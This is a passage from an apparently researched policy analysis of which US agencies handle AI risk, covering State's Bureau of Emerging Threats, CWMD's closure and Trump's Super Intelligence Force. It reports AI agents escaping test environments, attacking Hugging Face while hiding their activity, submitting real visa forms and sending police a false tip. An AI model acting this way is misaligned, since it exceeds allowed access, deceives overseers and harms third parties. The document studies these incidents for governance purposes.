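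The remaining option is to rely on agencies that already regulate particular industries or dangers. Mary Ellen Callahan, who ran Homeland Security's weapons office, had argued for using existing laws first, and Lord Harper made a similar case in Britain. These agencies know their fields well, but a model that escapes could affect several industries at once. The senators' point about jurisdictions is also a good argument against this option.

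### After the November elections

Democrats won both houses of Congress on 3 November 2026. By the next afternoon they had 237 House seats and 54 Senate seats, counting allied independents, according to Murray and Miranda's *After landslide win, Democrats now pressed to deliver on promises*. From January 2027 they will chair the committees, choose which bills get hearings and have subpoena power.

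National Law Review's *Blue Wave, New AI Rules?* expects Maria Cantwell to chair the Senate Commerce Committee, where both the Commerce bill and the Energy bill stalled. She wants enforceable safety standards written by NIST, independent audits before release and mandatory incident reports. Her position makes the Commerce Department more likely to be given responsibility for AI risk than the Energy Department or a new agency, although Democrats are divided and some would prefer federal charters for AI companies, like those for banks.

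The largest developers had also become less hostile to federal rules. OpenAI called for mandatory national safety rules on 9 September, according to Reuters. Sam Liccardo, a Democrat who represents much of Silicon Valley, said that month that both large developers and safety advocates supported disclosure and outside audits, Saxena reports. The companies might still oppose an office that could prohibit a release, and they might benefit from a national law that replaced stricter state rules.

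Hashim (2026), in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy*, predicts that in early 2027 Congress will pass a bill stronger than the FRONTIER Act, one that requires testing and government approval of the most powerful models. He expects Democrats to need only four Republican senators to reach the 60 votes that most bills require, and thinks Trump might sign because of his party's defeat and growing public concern about AI.

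The first part of this forecast is easier to believe than the second. The administration has opposed binding safety rules, and overriding a veto takes 67 votes in the Senate and 290 in the House, as Akin's *A Political Shakeup* (2026) notes. On the early count, Democrats would need 13 Republican senators and 53 Republican representatives to join them. Trump may well change his mind, but a bill that depends on this is not the most likely outcome.

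Supporters could instead attach a provision to a law that Trump would find hard to veto, as they did with the steering committee. The next annual defence act is an obvious candidate. Congress was still negotiating the fiscal 2027 act in the second half of November, according to Defense Daily's *HASC Chair Rogers Casts Doubt On ‘Right To Repair’ Reform*. If the negotiators leave CAISI out, Democrats can try again with the following year's act, when they will control both armed services committees.

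Congress can conduct oversight without the president's signature. House Democratic committee leaders have asked five frontier AI companies to report safety incidents to Congress within 48 hours of detecting them, including cases where a model acts against its developer's intentions. The companies can decline for now, but from January the new chairs could subpoena their records.

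## State's new bureau and the closing of Homeland Security's weapons office, 2025 to 2026

While Congress considered which office should be responsible for AI risk, two departments reorganized their own offices. The State Department merged ISN, the nonproliferation bureau that had commissioned Gladstone's report, into a larger bureau and created a Bureau of Emerging Threats (ET) to lead the department's work on AI. Homeland Security closed CWMD, the weapons office that had studied AI for President Biden, and divided its work among seven parts of the department.

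### Rubio's plan

In March 2025 Poblete (2025), a former assistant secretary who had led State's verification bureau, asked a House subcommittee whether the department's arms-control bureaus suited current threats and could adapt to emerging ones. Secretary of State Marco Rubio evidently thought they could not. On 22 April he told staff by email that a "bloated bureaucracy" was stifling innovation, and announced he would cut the department's bureaus and offices from 734 to 602. Kimball (2025), in *State Reorganization to Merge Arms Control, Nonproliferation Offices*, notes that the department had already reorganized its arms-control and nonproliferation bureaus four times since the late 1990s.

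This time it merged ISN with the Bureau of Arms Control, Deterrence, and Stability, the latest name for the old verification bureau, to form the Bureau of Arms Control and Nonproliferation (ACN). The under secretary for arms control, who had overseen three bureaus, would now oversee five: ACN, ET, and the bureau that works with the military, plus two from elsewhere in the department that dealt with terrorism and drugs.

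In the plan that the State Department sent to Congress, its *Congressional Notification Transmittal Letter* (2025), the department's intelligence bureau still reported to Rubio. An early account, Nextgov's *State Department moves cyber and intelligence bureaus under agencywide reorg* (2025), had incorrectly reported that ET would take over that bureau, which would have given ET its own analysts to follow foreign AI programmes.

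The Foreign Service Journal (2025) dates that notification to 29 May. The department planned to finish the changes by 1 July, and DiNanno, the under secretary, later said his bureaus were reorganised in July. By contrast, one committee chairman's objection had delayed the department's 2019 plan for a cyber and emerging-technology bureau by a year and a half.

In the same month that it created a bureau for new dangers, the department planned to cut up to 3,448 of its 18,730 domestic staff, or 18 per cent, through layoffs and voluntary departures. The under secretary for arms control's group, whose staff deal with those dangers, would lose 245 of 1,099, or 22 per cent.

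### Where State's AI work went

The department planned to build ET from four existing offices. Three came from the Bureau of Cyberspace and Digital Policy, which had opened in 2022. The fourth was the Office of Emerging Security Challenges, which had listed AI in its mission since at least December 2020. According to the notification, ET would have "dedicated teams" for autonomous weapons, AI, the militarisation of space and engineered bioweapons.

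Other parts of the department's work on AI went elsewhere.

| Earlier office | Its work on AI | New home | Under secretary in charge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Office of Emerging Security Challenges | What AI means for national security | ET | Arms control |
| Three offices of the cyber bureau | Threats in cyberspace, including those that AI may worsen | ET | Arms control |
| ISN | Gladstone's report; grants to protect AI research and prevent its use for weapons | ACN | Arms control |
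| Special envoy for critical and emerging technology | Diplomacy with other countries on AI, computing and biotechnology | What remained of the cyber bureau | Economic growth |

The new bureau closely resembles the one Mike Pompeo approved in January 2021 but never opened. Like that plan, the 2025 reorganisation divides cyber policy between two under secretaries, a drawback GAO had raised with the department. It also divides AI policy in the same way.

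The merger did give ACN both the chemical and biological weapons treaties, which separate bureaus had handled since 2010. In *Arms Control and Transforming International Security Functions at the State Department*, DiNanno (2026) told the Senate Foreign Relations Committee that the merged bureaus had often been "at odds with each other". But ET was to have the team on engineered bioweapons, so a company whose model could help design a pathogen might still have to deal with two bureaus, ACN for the treaty and ET for the technology.

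ACN also kept the offices for export controls and for protecting American technology. ET therefore leads on AI threats but doesn't run the department's share of chip controls, which Gladstone had thought might be the most important safeguard. The split may not cause problems, because the heads of both bureaus report to DiNanno and he can settle their disagreements. However, the bureaus that were merged in 2005 had kept quarrelling even though John Bolton had the same power over them.

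### The launch in March 2026

The State Department said little about its Bureau of Emerging Threats (ET) for most of a year. It formally notified Congress of the bureau's creation on Friday 20 March 2026 and announced it publicly the following Monday, according to ABC News' *State Department launches effort to counter cyberattacks, AI risks from Iran, others* and JNS's *US State Department launches Bureau of Emerging Threats*. In an AI policy framework published that same Friday, the White House advised Congress not to create any new federal agency to regulate AI. ET does not conflict with that advice because it has no power to regulate companies.

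ET has five offices, which cover cybersecurity, critical infrastructure security, disruptive technology, space security and threat assessment. Its head is Anny Vu, a career diplomat who had recently led the American embassy in Beijing. AI appears to fall mainly to the Office of Disruptive Technology, given the office's name and because the department's spokesman cited AI and quantum computing as examples of such technology. The AI specialists therefore probably share that office with colleagues who work on other things.

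The bureau launched a few weeks after the United States and Israel had begun military action against Iran. Iranian and pro-Iranian hackers were a pressing concern, and officials named Iran first when they described ET's work to ABC News, then China, Russia, North Korea and foreign terrorist groups. Rubio had planned the bureau long before the war, but the war probably affected what officials chose to emphasise. It may also have drawn ET's early attention towards cyber attacks, which were already happening, and away from dangers that were still hypothetical.

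Officials did not disclose ET's budget, its staffing or how it would work with the agencies that already deal with cybersecurity. Computer Weekly's *US government launches Bureau of Emerging Threats* quotes David Small, a board member of the technology firm Xcape, who advised companies to keep working with CISA in the meantime. He expected ET to produce mostly sanctions and treaties, because its leaders are diplomats, and said sending cyber experts to the State Department was like asking a diplomat to repair a crashed operating system. The comparison is a little unfair, because repairing systems is CISA's job and a foreign ministry can contribute sanctions and treaties.

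### A remit without limits, except one

DiNanno testified the day after the announcement. He said ET "leads the Department in mitigating AI-related threats to national security", and that its remit was "unbounded in terms of domain", from the seabed to outer space and through every layer of computer technology. Officials in other bureaus now know where to send a warning about AI. The department had no office so clearly responsible when the Harris brothers were looking for the right one in 2021.

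DiNanno's account is about people who misuse technology, although one phrase in it, "AI-related threats to national security", would literally include an AI system that escapes from its developer and damages American networks. He said the department had created ET because it had not considered how adversaries might turn new technology into weapons, and he described the bureau's work on AI as countering "malicious uses". One of its tasks is to penalize adversaries who act maliciously with AI systems. Security Today's *State Department Launches Bureau of Emerging Threats* (2026) similarly describes a focus on espionage and military advantage.

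ET's remit covers any kind of technology but seems meant for threats from hostile governments or groups. It suits weaponisation risk, but it includes accidents and loss of control only if ET's leaders read their job more broadly than DiNanno described it. When an AI system evades its own operators, nobody is using it as a weapon, and sanctions would have no obvious target.

DiNanno mentioned another task that might be read more broadly, promoting American AI security as an international "gold standard". If security includes keeping control of an AI system, ET could encourage other governments to require the safeguards that CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing centre, recommends to developers. But the phrase also sounds like a way to sell American technology. A bureau that advertises American AI as the safest would find it awkward to warn other countries about an accident at an American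 company.

Suppose the model that copied itself to rented servers had done so in spring 2026. If the servers were in Virginia, ET would have had no clear role in the response. If they were abroad, ET could have asked the host government to have them switched off, and its staff from the cyber bureau would probably have known whom to call. No other bureau in the department seems better placed to do this. The work would be useful, but it would begin only after the escape and would not help explain it.

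A foreign accident might be harder for ET to handle. If a Chinese company lost control of a system that then broke into American networks, the evidence could look very much like a Chinese attack. A bureau whose job is to find and punish adversaries might be slow to consider an accident, and the mistake could be dangerous if the United States retaliated. ET's Office of Threat Assessment could guard against this by considering accidents from the start, but DiNanno's testimony does not show that he had asked it to.

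Congress could settle the question by writing ET's duties into law. Keith Self, a Republican, introduced a bill to do so in September 2025. *H.R. 5247* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2025) would require the department to have a Bureau of Emerging Threats under an assistant secretary, who would advise the Secretary of State on autonomous weapons, engineered bioweapons and "emerging uses of artificial intelligence", among other subjects. The assistant secretary would also work to reduce threats from military applications of AI. A statute would make ET harder to abolish, just as the verification bureau's statute helped it in 2005. But both of the bill's phrases about AI concern how people use it, so it would still be unclear whether ET's duties include loss of control. The bill does allow the under secretary to assign further duties, which would be the easiest way to add loss of control.

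### Had State overlooked these threats?

DiNanno told the senators that the department previously "did not anticipate or respond to how adversaries could weaponize technological changes". This is wrong about the department as a whole. One of the offices that became part of ET had been responsible for AI and national security for more than four years. ISN had commissioned Gladstone's report and offered grants for work to keep people from using AI models to make weapons. The department's advisory board had also reported on the subject in 2023.

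Before the reorganisation, the department also had a special envoy for emerging technology. According to an announcement on the U.S. Indo-Pacific Command website, the envoy's office would work with foreign partners on technologies, including AI, that would transform "our societies, economies, and security". The announcement was more about competition and cooperation than about attacks, so it slightly supports DiNanno, but it still shows that the department had seen the security side of AI.

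DiNanno's claim would have been easier to defend if he had said only that the earlier offices were scattered and that no bureau led the others on AI threats. A plan to create a lead bureau had already failed once, and the department never said publicly whether ISN had added AI to its list of monitored risks. DiNanno was also asking senators to support a bureau his department had just created, which gave him a reason to describe the past as worse than it was.

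He could report few results from the new arrangement yet. He described ACN's achievements over several pages of his testimony, with figures for nuclear agreements and visa refusals. His main example for ET was an American inspection of a Chinese research station in Antarctica, the first at that station since 2012. He gave no example of completed work on AI.

### Arguments about the reorganisation

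The best case for the change came from Schwartz and Wier (2025), two former deputy assistant secretaries at the State Department who disliked much of the rest of Rubio's plan. Drawing on their time there, they argued in *One Beneficial Idea in the Trump Administration’s Plans*, a commentary for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, that the department gives priority to relations with particular countries and has always sidelined the under secretary for arms control. For example, they thought a stronger under secretary might have stopped the Biden administration, in its last days, from removing three Indian nuclear organisations from an export-control list.

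Their argument also applies to AI. An official who wants to keep advanced chips or model weights from a friendly country will have to deal with colleagues whose job is to maintain good relations with it. The under secretary now also oversees most of the department's security aid, almost $9 billion for fiscal 2025 by DiNanno's count, and could offer or withhold some of it to win a government's cooperation. ET might benefit from that bargaining power even if its own budget is small.

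Schwartz and Wier were more tentative about ET itself. They found its role unclear, but expected the department to deal better with the security problems of AI, quantum computing and biotechnology if it brought its efforts together. They also wrote that ET would build on Biden's special envoy, but the notification moved the envoy's functions to the cyber bureau, under a different under secretary. This weakens their case for ET, because the department brought together only some of the efforts they had in mind.

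They added that the under secretary would need more people. In fiscal 2024 his front office was much smaller than those of the other under secretaries for policy, the largest of which had twice as many staff. They thought money and staff would matter much more than whether ISN and the arms control bureau were one bureau or two. GAO found that the 2005 merger left some offices overworked and others with too little to do, which supports their view.

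Kimball reports a gloomier view among current and former officials. They expected arms control and nonproliferation to get less time from one assistant secretary than from two, and an under secretary with five bureaus to have less time for each. They also feared that layoffs and retirements would remove specialists whom other departments also relied on. A diplomat can learn the outlines of a weapons treaty in a few months, but an experienced colleague's knowledge of a particular country's laboratories is hard to replace.

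Cyber diplomats also complained about the reorganisation. The head of the cyber bureau had reported to the deputy secretary of state, but Rubio moved the bureau down a level, to the under secretary for economic growth. Chris Painter, the department's top cyber diplomat from 2011 to 2017, told Cybersecurity Dive that "hard security issues" would probably get less attention there. ET partly addresses this concern, since three of the bureau's offices moved with it to an under secretary who works on security full time. But this raises another objection, that the department has split cyber diplomacy in two. A foreign government that wants to discuss both an AI company's security practices and its exports may now have to talk to both halves.

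Supporters and critics also disagreed about whether cybersecurity and AI belong in a bureau for emerging threats. Inside Cybersecurity reports that James Lewis, a former cyber diplomat, thought the reorganisation could help the department do its cyber work, while Fixler, a cyber researcher, disagreed and objected to how the bureau would classify cybersecurity and AI. Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs told Computer Weekly that the threats ET covers had emerged long ago. But he approved of giving cyber, AI and space to the under secretary responsible for nuclear weapons, because governments already use them together in war, though he doubted that diplomats could work fast enough to keep up.

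Krell's reason for approving of ET is sound for weaponisation risk. For loss of control, it would have made more sense to keep AI with the people who deal with companies and scientists, because they are more likely to hear first that something has gone wrong. The department could still require ET and the cyber bureau to share reports of AI incidents. Freeman and Rossi's remedy of formal agreements would be easy to apply here, since an agreement between two bureaus needs only the secretary's approval.

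### The end of CWMD

Homeland Security's weapons office, CWMD, had been in trouble for longer. Its authorisation lapsed in December 2023, while it was working on its report about AI. Congress kept funding it, which allowed it to continue, but it then depended on each spending law.

The fiscal 2026 appropriations law ended CWMD. The Congressional Research Service's *Department of Homeland Security Appropriations* (2026) reports that the House Appropriations Committee's first version already gave Customs and Border Protection $37.7 million for radiation detection systems that CWMD had previously funded. Negotiators from both chambers then agreed to transfer all of CWMD's functions, according to an explanatory statement published by the Senate Appropriations Committee.

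It took months to turn the agreement into law. The House passed the bill on 22 January 2026 and an almost identical one on 5 March. On 24 March, the Congressional Research Service still listed both as having passed only the House. Coyle (2026) reported on 19 May, in the blog post *DHS CWMD Office to Close* on Chemical Facility Security News, that the first bill had recently passed and that CWMD no longer existed.

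Coyle began with a LinkedIn post in which CWMD's training manager said her group had moved to the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA). This is thin evidence for the closure of a federal office, but the explanatory statement supports it. The negotiators had assigned CWMD's training to FEMA and provided for the civil service coordinator Coyle describes. Coyle's own post is the later source on the bill's passage, and the transfer of the training staff suggests that the department was already carrying out the agreement.

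The name of the Countering Weapons of Mass Destruction Office (CWMD) is still in use after the office's closing. Coyle points out that the U.S. Code still provides for the office under an assistant secretary, and the negotiators' instructions for dissolving it use its name in the new coordinator's title. A mention of CWMD in a 2026 budget account or bill is therefore weak evidence that the office is still working. Coyle wants Congress to rewrite the law to match the new arrangement and specify what the department should achieve.

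### What went where

The negotiators listed twenty pieces of CWMD's work, worth about $375 million. The table adds them up by recipient.

| Part of Homeland Security | What it received | Fiscal 2026 funding |
|---|---|---|
| Office of the Secretary | CBRN risk assessment and planning of detection; the National Biosurveillance Integration Center | $57.2 million |
| Customs and Border Protection | Radiation monitors at ports; detectors for rail and for officers | $42.1 million |
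| Transportation Security Administration | Portable detectors | $1.3 million |
| Coast Guard | Handheld and portable detectors | $2.0 million |
| Secret Service | Portable detectors | $1.3 million |
| FEMA | Training and exercises; the Securing the Cities programme; a biological support programme; operational support | $216.7 million |
| Science and Technology Directorate | Research, technical forensics and development of detectors | $54.4 million |

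Much of this makes sense. Customs and Border Protection, which had complained about the radiation monitors CWMD was buying for it, will now buy them itself. Coyle approves of this transfer and thinks FEMA may be a good place for the training, because it already runs much of the department's.

AI does not appear in the list or the accompanying instructions. CWMD's report for Biden was a risk assessment, so the most natural office to continue that work is the Office of Strategy, Policy, and Plans, which received the CBRN risk assessments. That budget line is $33.2 million, less than a tenth of what CWMD's functions received, and it also pays for planning the detection system. The Science and Technology Directorate could take on technical questions, such as whether a model's advice would work in a laboratory. But the negotiators did not tell either of them to continue CWMD's work on AI.

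In 2024 a spokesperson said that CWMD would add AI to its threat assessments, planning and purchases. To keep that promise now, the policy office would have to cover AI in its assessments, several agencies would have to consider it when buying detectors, and FEMA would have to add it to the training. Each could reasonably assume that another was following the subject, just as officials had told the Harrises in 2021 that others were following it.

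The negotiators told the Secretary of Homeland Security to appoint a coordinator for chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and explosive threats across the department, and to pay for the post out of the transferred money. The secretary also had to brief Congress within 90 days of the law's enactment on how the department would avoid any "degradation" of CWMD's former functions. If the coordinator treats AI as part of weapons risk, the department will again have someone responsible for it.

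The coordinator will have less standing than CWMD's head had. The coordinator will be a senior civil servant, while CWMD's head was an assistant secretary and, by law, the secretary's principal adviser on weapons of mass destruction. Coyle expects the change to considerably reduce the influence of this work within the department. He is probably right, although CWMD's head could not give orders to the rest of the department either.

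Losing a common staff may matter more than losing rank. When CWMD wrote its report on AI, it could draw on its own people who tracked disease outbreaks, assessed threats and trained local police, all under one boss. The new coordinator will have to borrow such people from FEMA, the research directorate and elsewhere. A company that discovers its model can help with a chemical weapon should still be able to reach someone at Homeland Security, but that person may need longer to assemble the experts to judge how serious it is.

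## The incidents of 2026 and the Super Intelligence Force

In July 2026 OpenAI faced something close to the second hypothetical call, about a model that evades its operators. Between 11 and 13 July, AI agents it was testing escaped their test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for other developers. Nearly 700 agents took part and tried to hide their activity, according to IBTimes UK's *Trump Called AI Safety a 'Hoax'*. They were pursuing a goal that people had set for the test, but nobody had told them to attack another company.

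### Who heard about the incidents, and when

Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July. According to OpenAI's technical report on the incident, the company did not work out that its own agents were involved until 20 July. A legal duty to report AI incidents would not have produced a warning from OpenAI during the attack, because the company did not yet know it had anything to report.

AI developers apparently had no legal duty to report such incidents to the government. Biden's reporting rule for developers had lost its basis in January 2025. The Treasury, the NSA and CISA were still designing the voluntary process that Trump had ordered in June, and it was meant for models about to be released, not for agents in a test. The best evidence that no duty existed is the charter of the task force that Trump set up in October. According to Hindustan Times, the charter proposes examining whether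 the law should require AI laboratories to tell the government about breaches, hacks and attempts to bypass safeguards.

Anthropic announced on 30 July that its models had broken into three organisations during misconfigured tests going back to April, Anadolu Agency reported. In September OpenAI revealed six more incidents and published its own framework for reporting misalignment, AI behaviour that departs from what people intended (Wheatley, 2026, *OpenAI unveils new framework for reporting 'AI misalignment'*). Later that month it disclosed that its agents had probed US government sites, the Associated Press reported. Developers often disclosed such escapes weeks or months late, sometimes only after independent researchers had found them, according to a Reuters report carried by Channel NewsAsia, *Trump's AI task force met Thursday, discussed AI-powered cyberattacks*.

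Most of these disclosures were public announcements. The best-documented report to a federal office came from Anthropic in October. During a test, one of its models was supposed to fill in a practice copy of a government form. When the copy failed to load, the model found the real form on a State Department website and submitted it there (Hoefer 2026, *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*). It filed 20 incomplete visa applications, one in May and 19 in August. The State Department processed none of them and said its systems were never compromised. An Anthropic model also sent the Philadelphia police a false tip about a homicide.

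Anthropic discovered these incidents in late September. It told the State Department about the visa applications on Thursday 8 October and gave details to Trump's new task force the next day, according to *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate* (Curi, Caputo and Fried, 2026). Anthropic presumably contacted the department because it owned the website, and would have done the same in 2021, before the department had commissioned Gladstone's report or had a bureau for AI threats.

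Most of the delay came before Anthropic knew what had happened. The application in May went unnoticed for about four months, and Anthropic then took one to two weeks to contact the department. A duty to report at once would have shortened only those one to two weeks. Companies would have to watch their models more closely during tests to notice such incidents sooner, and the government's only measure on this is the voluntary guidance of 16 October.

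Thallam (2026), in *With Mythos, a Fable as Old as Time*, blames the developers' test environments more than their models, and argues that years-old cybersecurity standards would have prevented the failures. If he is right, the government needs no new office for this problem, because CISA and the NSA already know how to isolate a computer system. His explanation fits the visa case, in which a sealed environment would have kept the model away from the real form. It is less reassuring about agents in ordinary use, which often need internet access to do their work. Thallam also thinks Congress could plausibly set up a system for reporting incidents.

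### Powers the government already had

The government had used a much stronger power a month before the attack on Hugging Face. In June 2026 it issued an export-control directive that barred foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5, Anthropic's latest models. Anthropic took both offline to comply, presumably because it could not reliably tell which users were foreign. The company said the security issue the government had raised did not justify the directive. More than 100 cybersecurity executives and experts asked the administration to lift it, arguing that the directive could help America's adversaries more than it hurt them, according to an Associated Press report in Broadband Breakfast, *Cybersecurity Execs Urge the Trump Administration to Ease Restrictions* (2026).

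The government can sometimes use export controls to force a leading model off the market without a licensing law. But export controls are meant to stop foreigners from getting a technology, so they suit the risk of weaponisation and might also apply to a model that copies itself to servers abroad. They give the government no obvious way to stop an American company from running a badly isolated test in the United States.

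The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer-protection and competition law, can also investigate AI companies without new legislation. On 30 September an FTC official confirmed to Reuters that the commission was investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other developers. Axios reported that the inquiry began before OpenAI disclosed its role in the Hugging Face attack, so the attack cannot have prompted it. The commission can demand documents and take companies to court over unfair or deceptive practices, which could include misleading customers about how safe a model is. These powers are less suited to cases where the victim is another company or a government website.

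The Justice Department created its own Super Intelligence Task Force in a memorandum of 13 October and announced it on 5 November. Bracewell's *The Implications Of DOJ’s New Super Intelligence Task Force* (2026) describes a body that coordinates criminal and civil cases involving AI, recommends priorities, writes guidance for prosecutors and serves as the department's contact with the president's task force. The FBI and the National Security Division have representatives on it. When the task force asks, the department's other offices should notify it as they open an AI investigation and before they seek charges.

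Engadget's *DOJ just launched something called the Super Intelligence Task Force* (2026) reports that Attorney General Todd Blanche said the aim was to keep "bad actors at home or abroad" from manipulating the technology. The memorandum mentions foreign states, criminal organisations, and individuals or companies engaged in fraud or other unlawful conduct, all of which involve people misusing AI. If an AI agent breaks into a company and nobody meant it to, prosecutors will struggle to find someone who intended a crime. Computer-crime law already had this weakness in 2021.

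### September's meetings

By September the government was receiving plenty of public advice. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for a coordinated slowdown so that companies could evaluate new models properly, and Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of xAI supported him. Geoffrey Hinton, a computer scientist and Nobel laureate who warns that people may lose control of AI, addressed members of Congress that month.

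In mid-September, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, put President Trump on speakerphone at a technology conference in Los Angeles. Trump told the audience that fears of AI taking over were "all a hoax", but also said that "we have to be careful". In a University of Massachusetts poll cited by IBTimes UK, 57 per cent of Americans said Trump had handled AI poorly and 23 per cent said he had handled it well.

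On 29 September Trump had lunch at the White House with technology executives. They discussed AI safety, the industry's growth and data centre construction, according to El Cronista's *What is Trump’s ‘Super Intelligence Force’?*. As the meeting ended, Trump and six of the executives signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The six were Sundar Pichai of Google, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Amodei, Musk and Huang.

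The accord calls for outside reviews, risk assessments and internal checks on what models can do and how they behave. It covers cyber, biological and chemical threats, as well as unintended actions by the models, according to Shorouk News' *توصية أمريكية لشركات الذكاء الاصطناعي على الإبلاغ عن حوادث الأمن السيبراني*, which relays reporting by Bloomberg. The executives also promised to meet regularly to agree on good practice. The accord apparently has no legal force. Trump called it "morally binding", which presumably puts the obligation on the people who signed. One of them, Huang, had resigned from Nvidia by mid-November.

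Some of this advice can be traced to later decisions. Amodei's essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, proposed slowing down and putting outside evaluators inside AI companies. The accord includes outside reviews but no slowdown, so the administration seems to have taken the part of the industry's advice that was easiest for it to accept. Even that link is uncertain, because bills the House Science Committee approved over the summer already included independent audits.

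El Cronista reports that Trump had announced plans for a task force earlier in September, so the lunch cannot have given him the idea. According to Shorouk News, he formed it after a series of AI security breaches had made public concern too great for the administration to ignore. Hinton's session is harder to connect with what followed, because he was speaking to Congress, and the accord and the task force both came from the White House. Congress passed no AI law in the following weeks.

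These events clearly fit Kingdon's idea of a policy window. The problem had become visible in July, an election was five weeks away when the executives signed, and the companies had proposals ready. Unlike the Harrises in 2021, the companies' heads did not have to search for an office that would listen to them.

### The task force and its charter

On 4 October Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force in a social media post. Its name follows Executive Order 14434, which he had signed on the day of the accord and which ordered that AI be called "super intelligence". STL.News' *Trump Creates ‘Super Intelligence Force’ for AI Policy* (2026) notes that the order applies only to documents that no statute governs. The order gave no office responsibility for AI risk.

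Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, chairs the Force, which reports to Trump and his chief of staff, Susie Wiles. The group has 120 days to report on AI's risks and opportunities and to "determine the federal government’s responsibility", according to the Wall Street Journal, as quoted in Political Wire's *New AI Czar Unveils Goals* (2026). Five years before Trump gave the group this task, officials had told the Harrises that AI risk was someone else's job.

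The reported charter is broad for four months' work. The Force will examine risks to finance, energy, transport, agriculture, emergency services, the water supply and biosecurity. Its report must also cover cybersecurity, civil liberties, standards for advanced models and the possible consequences of too much regulation. *Trump launches Super Intelligence Force with Jay Clayton as AI czar* (Riley, 2026) quotes an instruction to plan for "SI-enabled threats to our society" while preventing "overregulation and regulatory capture". The Force will also recommend how agencies can respond better using their existing powers.

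"SI-enabled" seems to describe attacks by people who use AI. The Force referred more clearly to loss of control at its first official meeting, on 15 October, when members agreed to commission a report from the president's science advisers. *White House's AI task force gets to work* (Gold, 2026) lists the report's three subjects as cybersecurity and infrastructure, biosecurity and dual-use applications, and "model control and accountability". Biden's order had commissioned studies of AI and weapons but none of AI systems that resist their operators. This report could fill that gap if "model control" means keeping such systems under control, as it appears to.

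The members also divided the work. The table draws on two accounts of the meeting, Channel NewsAsia's *US's AI task force sets path for study and reviews* and Stan's *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (2026), and adds each person's ordinary power over AI companies.

| Person | Regular job | Work on the Force | Power over AI companies in the regular job |
|---|---|---|---|
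| Jay Clayton | Director of National Intelligence | Chairs the group; carries out the accord with the National Cyber Director, Sean Cairncross | Little or none |
| Emil Michael | Under secretary of defense for research and engineering | Reporting of incidents and the response to them | Mostly through defence contracts |
| Scott Kupor | Director of the Office of Personnel Management | Critical infrastructure | None |
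| Andrew Ferguson | Chairman of the FTC | Law enforcement and responsibility | Can investigate and sue |
| David Sacks | Venture capitalist, and Trump's AI adviser until March 2026 | Leads the study of risks | None |

Other members include Vice President JD Vance, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. Sacks and Condoleezza Rice, who as secretary of state announced the merger that created ISN, advise from outside the government. The Force also plans to consult consumer groups, civil liberties advocates, religious organisations, infrastructure companies and AI developers.

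Some of these assignments are odd. Kupor's office manages the federal workforce, and CISA normally helps infrastructure companies defend their networks. *Inside Trump's new AI playbook* (Curi, 2026) describes Sacks as one of the officials and advisers most wary of rules that might slow developers down. He may still lead a fair study, but he is a technology investor, which makes him a risky choice for a group whose charter warns against regulatory capture.

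### An intelligence chief in charge

In 2021, the intelligence agencies had no claim to responsibility for a model that evaded its operators, unless a foreign state was involved. Their director, Clayton, now leads the group that will recommend who should deal with such a model. Curi expects him to bring cohesion to the group, as he does with the intelligence agencies. Those agencies mostly belong to departments with their own secretaries, so he has to coordinate people he does not fully command. A lead agency on AI faces much the same problem.

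Clayton can also receive classified test results and knows what the United States has learned about foreign AI programmes. This would help him tell a foreign accident from an attack, which ET might find difficult.

However, intelligence agencies mainly look abroad, and the law limits what they may collect about Americans. The companies whose models escaped in 2026 were American, and their employees may hesitate to confide in a spy chief. An office that works mostly in secret is also unlikely to provide the public explanations that critics already find missing at CAISI. Clayton also sees AI largely as a race. "The risk of not being first is high," he told the Wall Street Journal, and on CNBC he rejected a coordinated slowdown. He could still want to delay a single unsafe model, but companies will probably not expect him to ask for a delay.

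Trump may have chosen Clayton more for his career than for his office. Clayton used to chair the Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates financial markets, and he points to how it and the Federal Reserve worked out risk models with the industry. The choice of Kupor, a Silicon Valley veteran who runs the personnel office, also suggests that careers mattered more than offices. If so, the job belongs to Clayton rather than to the Office of the Director of National Intelligence, and the next director may not inherit it.

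### How the Force fits with the other offices

The Force has no model-testing programme of its own. The Commerce Department still manages the voluntary reviews, which by October had covered the leading models of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, Curi reports. Wiles and Bessent had quietly encouraged this kind of oversight, while Michael and Sacks were more sceptical. So CAISI has backers on the Force or close to it, but the person building the new reporting system is one of the two who were more sceptical.

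That system could also separate incident reports from model testing. Developers will send incident reports through a process that Michael, a Defense Department official, designs, but they send their models to the Commerce Department. A tester who doesn't hear that agents have learned to escape a particular test environment may keep using a similar one. A formal agreement to share reports, of the kind that Freeman and Rossi recommend, would prevent this.

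Neither the State Department nor the Energy Department has a named leader on the Force, but ET and Energy's laboratories keep their existing responsibilities. Kupor told Curi that the Force might recommend that different federal agencies regulate different parts of AI, which would confirm the existing shared arrangement.

The older offices also still act in their own names. Mowshowitz reports in *AI #197* that the National Cyber Director's office, the NSA and CISA issued a joint statement in early December on recent advances in cryptography and cybersecurity, and that they and several large technology companies urged a rapid move to encryption that can withstand quantum computers. Protecting networks was already these offices' job, so they could respond without waiting for the Force to decide who was responsible.

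### From a demand to an incentive

The Force's first case was Anthropic's report about the visa applications. On 9 October, before the Force had formally adopted its charter, its leaders declared that all AI companies must immediately disclose incidents and repair any harm. "This notification and remediation process is not optional," they said, and they called it a critical national security obligation. They also wanted companies to tell the public and the affected organisations, and warned that they would not tolerate delay.

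They did not name a law requiring this or a penalty for ignoring it, so a company that stayed silent would have broken no obvious rule. Their statement referred to the accord, which is voluntary, and their charter treats a legal duty to report as something to study. The demand may still work, since a company that wants government contracts has good reason to keep the White House happy.

At the first meeting six days later, the members discussed no new laws or rules, according to the White House account in NDTV's *Trump's AI Task Force To Commission Report On Technology's Risks*. Michael began work on ways for laboratories to give the government early warning of "breaches, hacks, jailbreaks, and other issues". A jailbreak is a trick that gets a model to ignore its safeguards. The three named categories involve security failures or attackers. If Michael's definition of "other issues" leaves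 out models that misbehave without damaging anyone's systems, the government will miss some of the most useful warnings.

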